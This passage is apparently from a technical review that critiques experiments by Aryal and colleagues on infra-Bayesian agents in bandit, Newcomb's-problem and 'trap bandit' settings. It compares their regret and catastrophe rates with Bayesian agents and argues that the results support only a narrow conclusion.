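This comparison depends entirely on the priors chosen for the Bayesians. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also choose arm 2. They describe staying on arm 2 as correct even if arm 1 keeps yielding more, because nature could lower arm 1's reward as soon as the agent switched. But Exp3, which they did not test, would eventually exploit arm 1 if that arm kept yielding 0.7. Exp3's average reward would still approach at least 0.4 whatever nature did.

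In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box holds either 10 dollars or nothing. They varied the predictor's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55 per cent and both boxes when it was lower, which is optimal. It knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. The experiment confirms that an agent can solve the problem by comparing the expected rewards of whole policies. As Aryal and colleagues note, an evidential agent would also take one box when the predictor is accurate.

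### The trap bandit

The most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents also have a prior over whether the world is safe, and either choose greedily or use Thompson sampling. Regret is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

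| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
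| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

Aryal and colleagues don't state the number of runs, their length or the chance of a catastrophe. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. That arm would then have an average reward of $0.7-10=-9.3$, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's, and pulling it 100 times would give a regret of 960. The catastrophe rates are all multiples of 0.5 per cent, so there may have been 200 runs.

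The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian that gives the risky world a probability of 0.01 when the true chance is 0.99, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. Even an inaccurate prior can make a greedy Bayesian cautious. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a greedy agent that has identified the better-paying arm expects $0.7-10\alpha$ from it, where $\alpha$ is its probability for the risky world, so it avoids the arm whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.04. An agent that started at 0.5 would therefore be cautious without a credal set.

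In safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. The agent works out which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it. Any agent that is pessimistic about which model is true fails to explore in this way, whereas IUCB is pessimistic only within each model. Over 100 rounds this caution is sensible, because the agent can lose at most 40 by being cautious but can lose 960 by pulling the dangerous arm.

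The comparison reverses over longer runs. An agent that pulls the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe and then switches for good loses nothing in a safe world and about 960 on average in a risky one, however long it runs, apart from the reward it loses while identifying that arm. An agent that permanently avoids the arm loses 0.4 per round in a safe world, which exceeds 960 after 2,400 rounds. The "trap" in this experiment takes away a lot of reward but doesn't prevent the agent from earning more later. If the trap were irreversible, the exploring agent would not have this advantage.

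The experiments favor the method in two ways. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent an uncertainty set that contained the true environment, so the experiments don't test what happens when the set is wrong. They also chose Bayesian priors that lead to bad decisions in the risky cases, although they report the safe case in which their agent does worse. The results support only the narrow conclusion that a maximin agent with a correct uncertainty set can avoid large losses that a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior would suffer. They provide no evidence about the learning rates in the regret theorems, because the experiments don't include IUCB, Estimations-to-Decisions or Kosoy and Pathak's learner, and the regret bounds for the agent they tested are linear in the number of rounds.

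O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband tested learning more directly in matrix-game experiments, where Exp3 did worse than methods that estimated the unknown payoffs.
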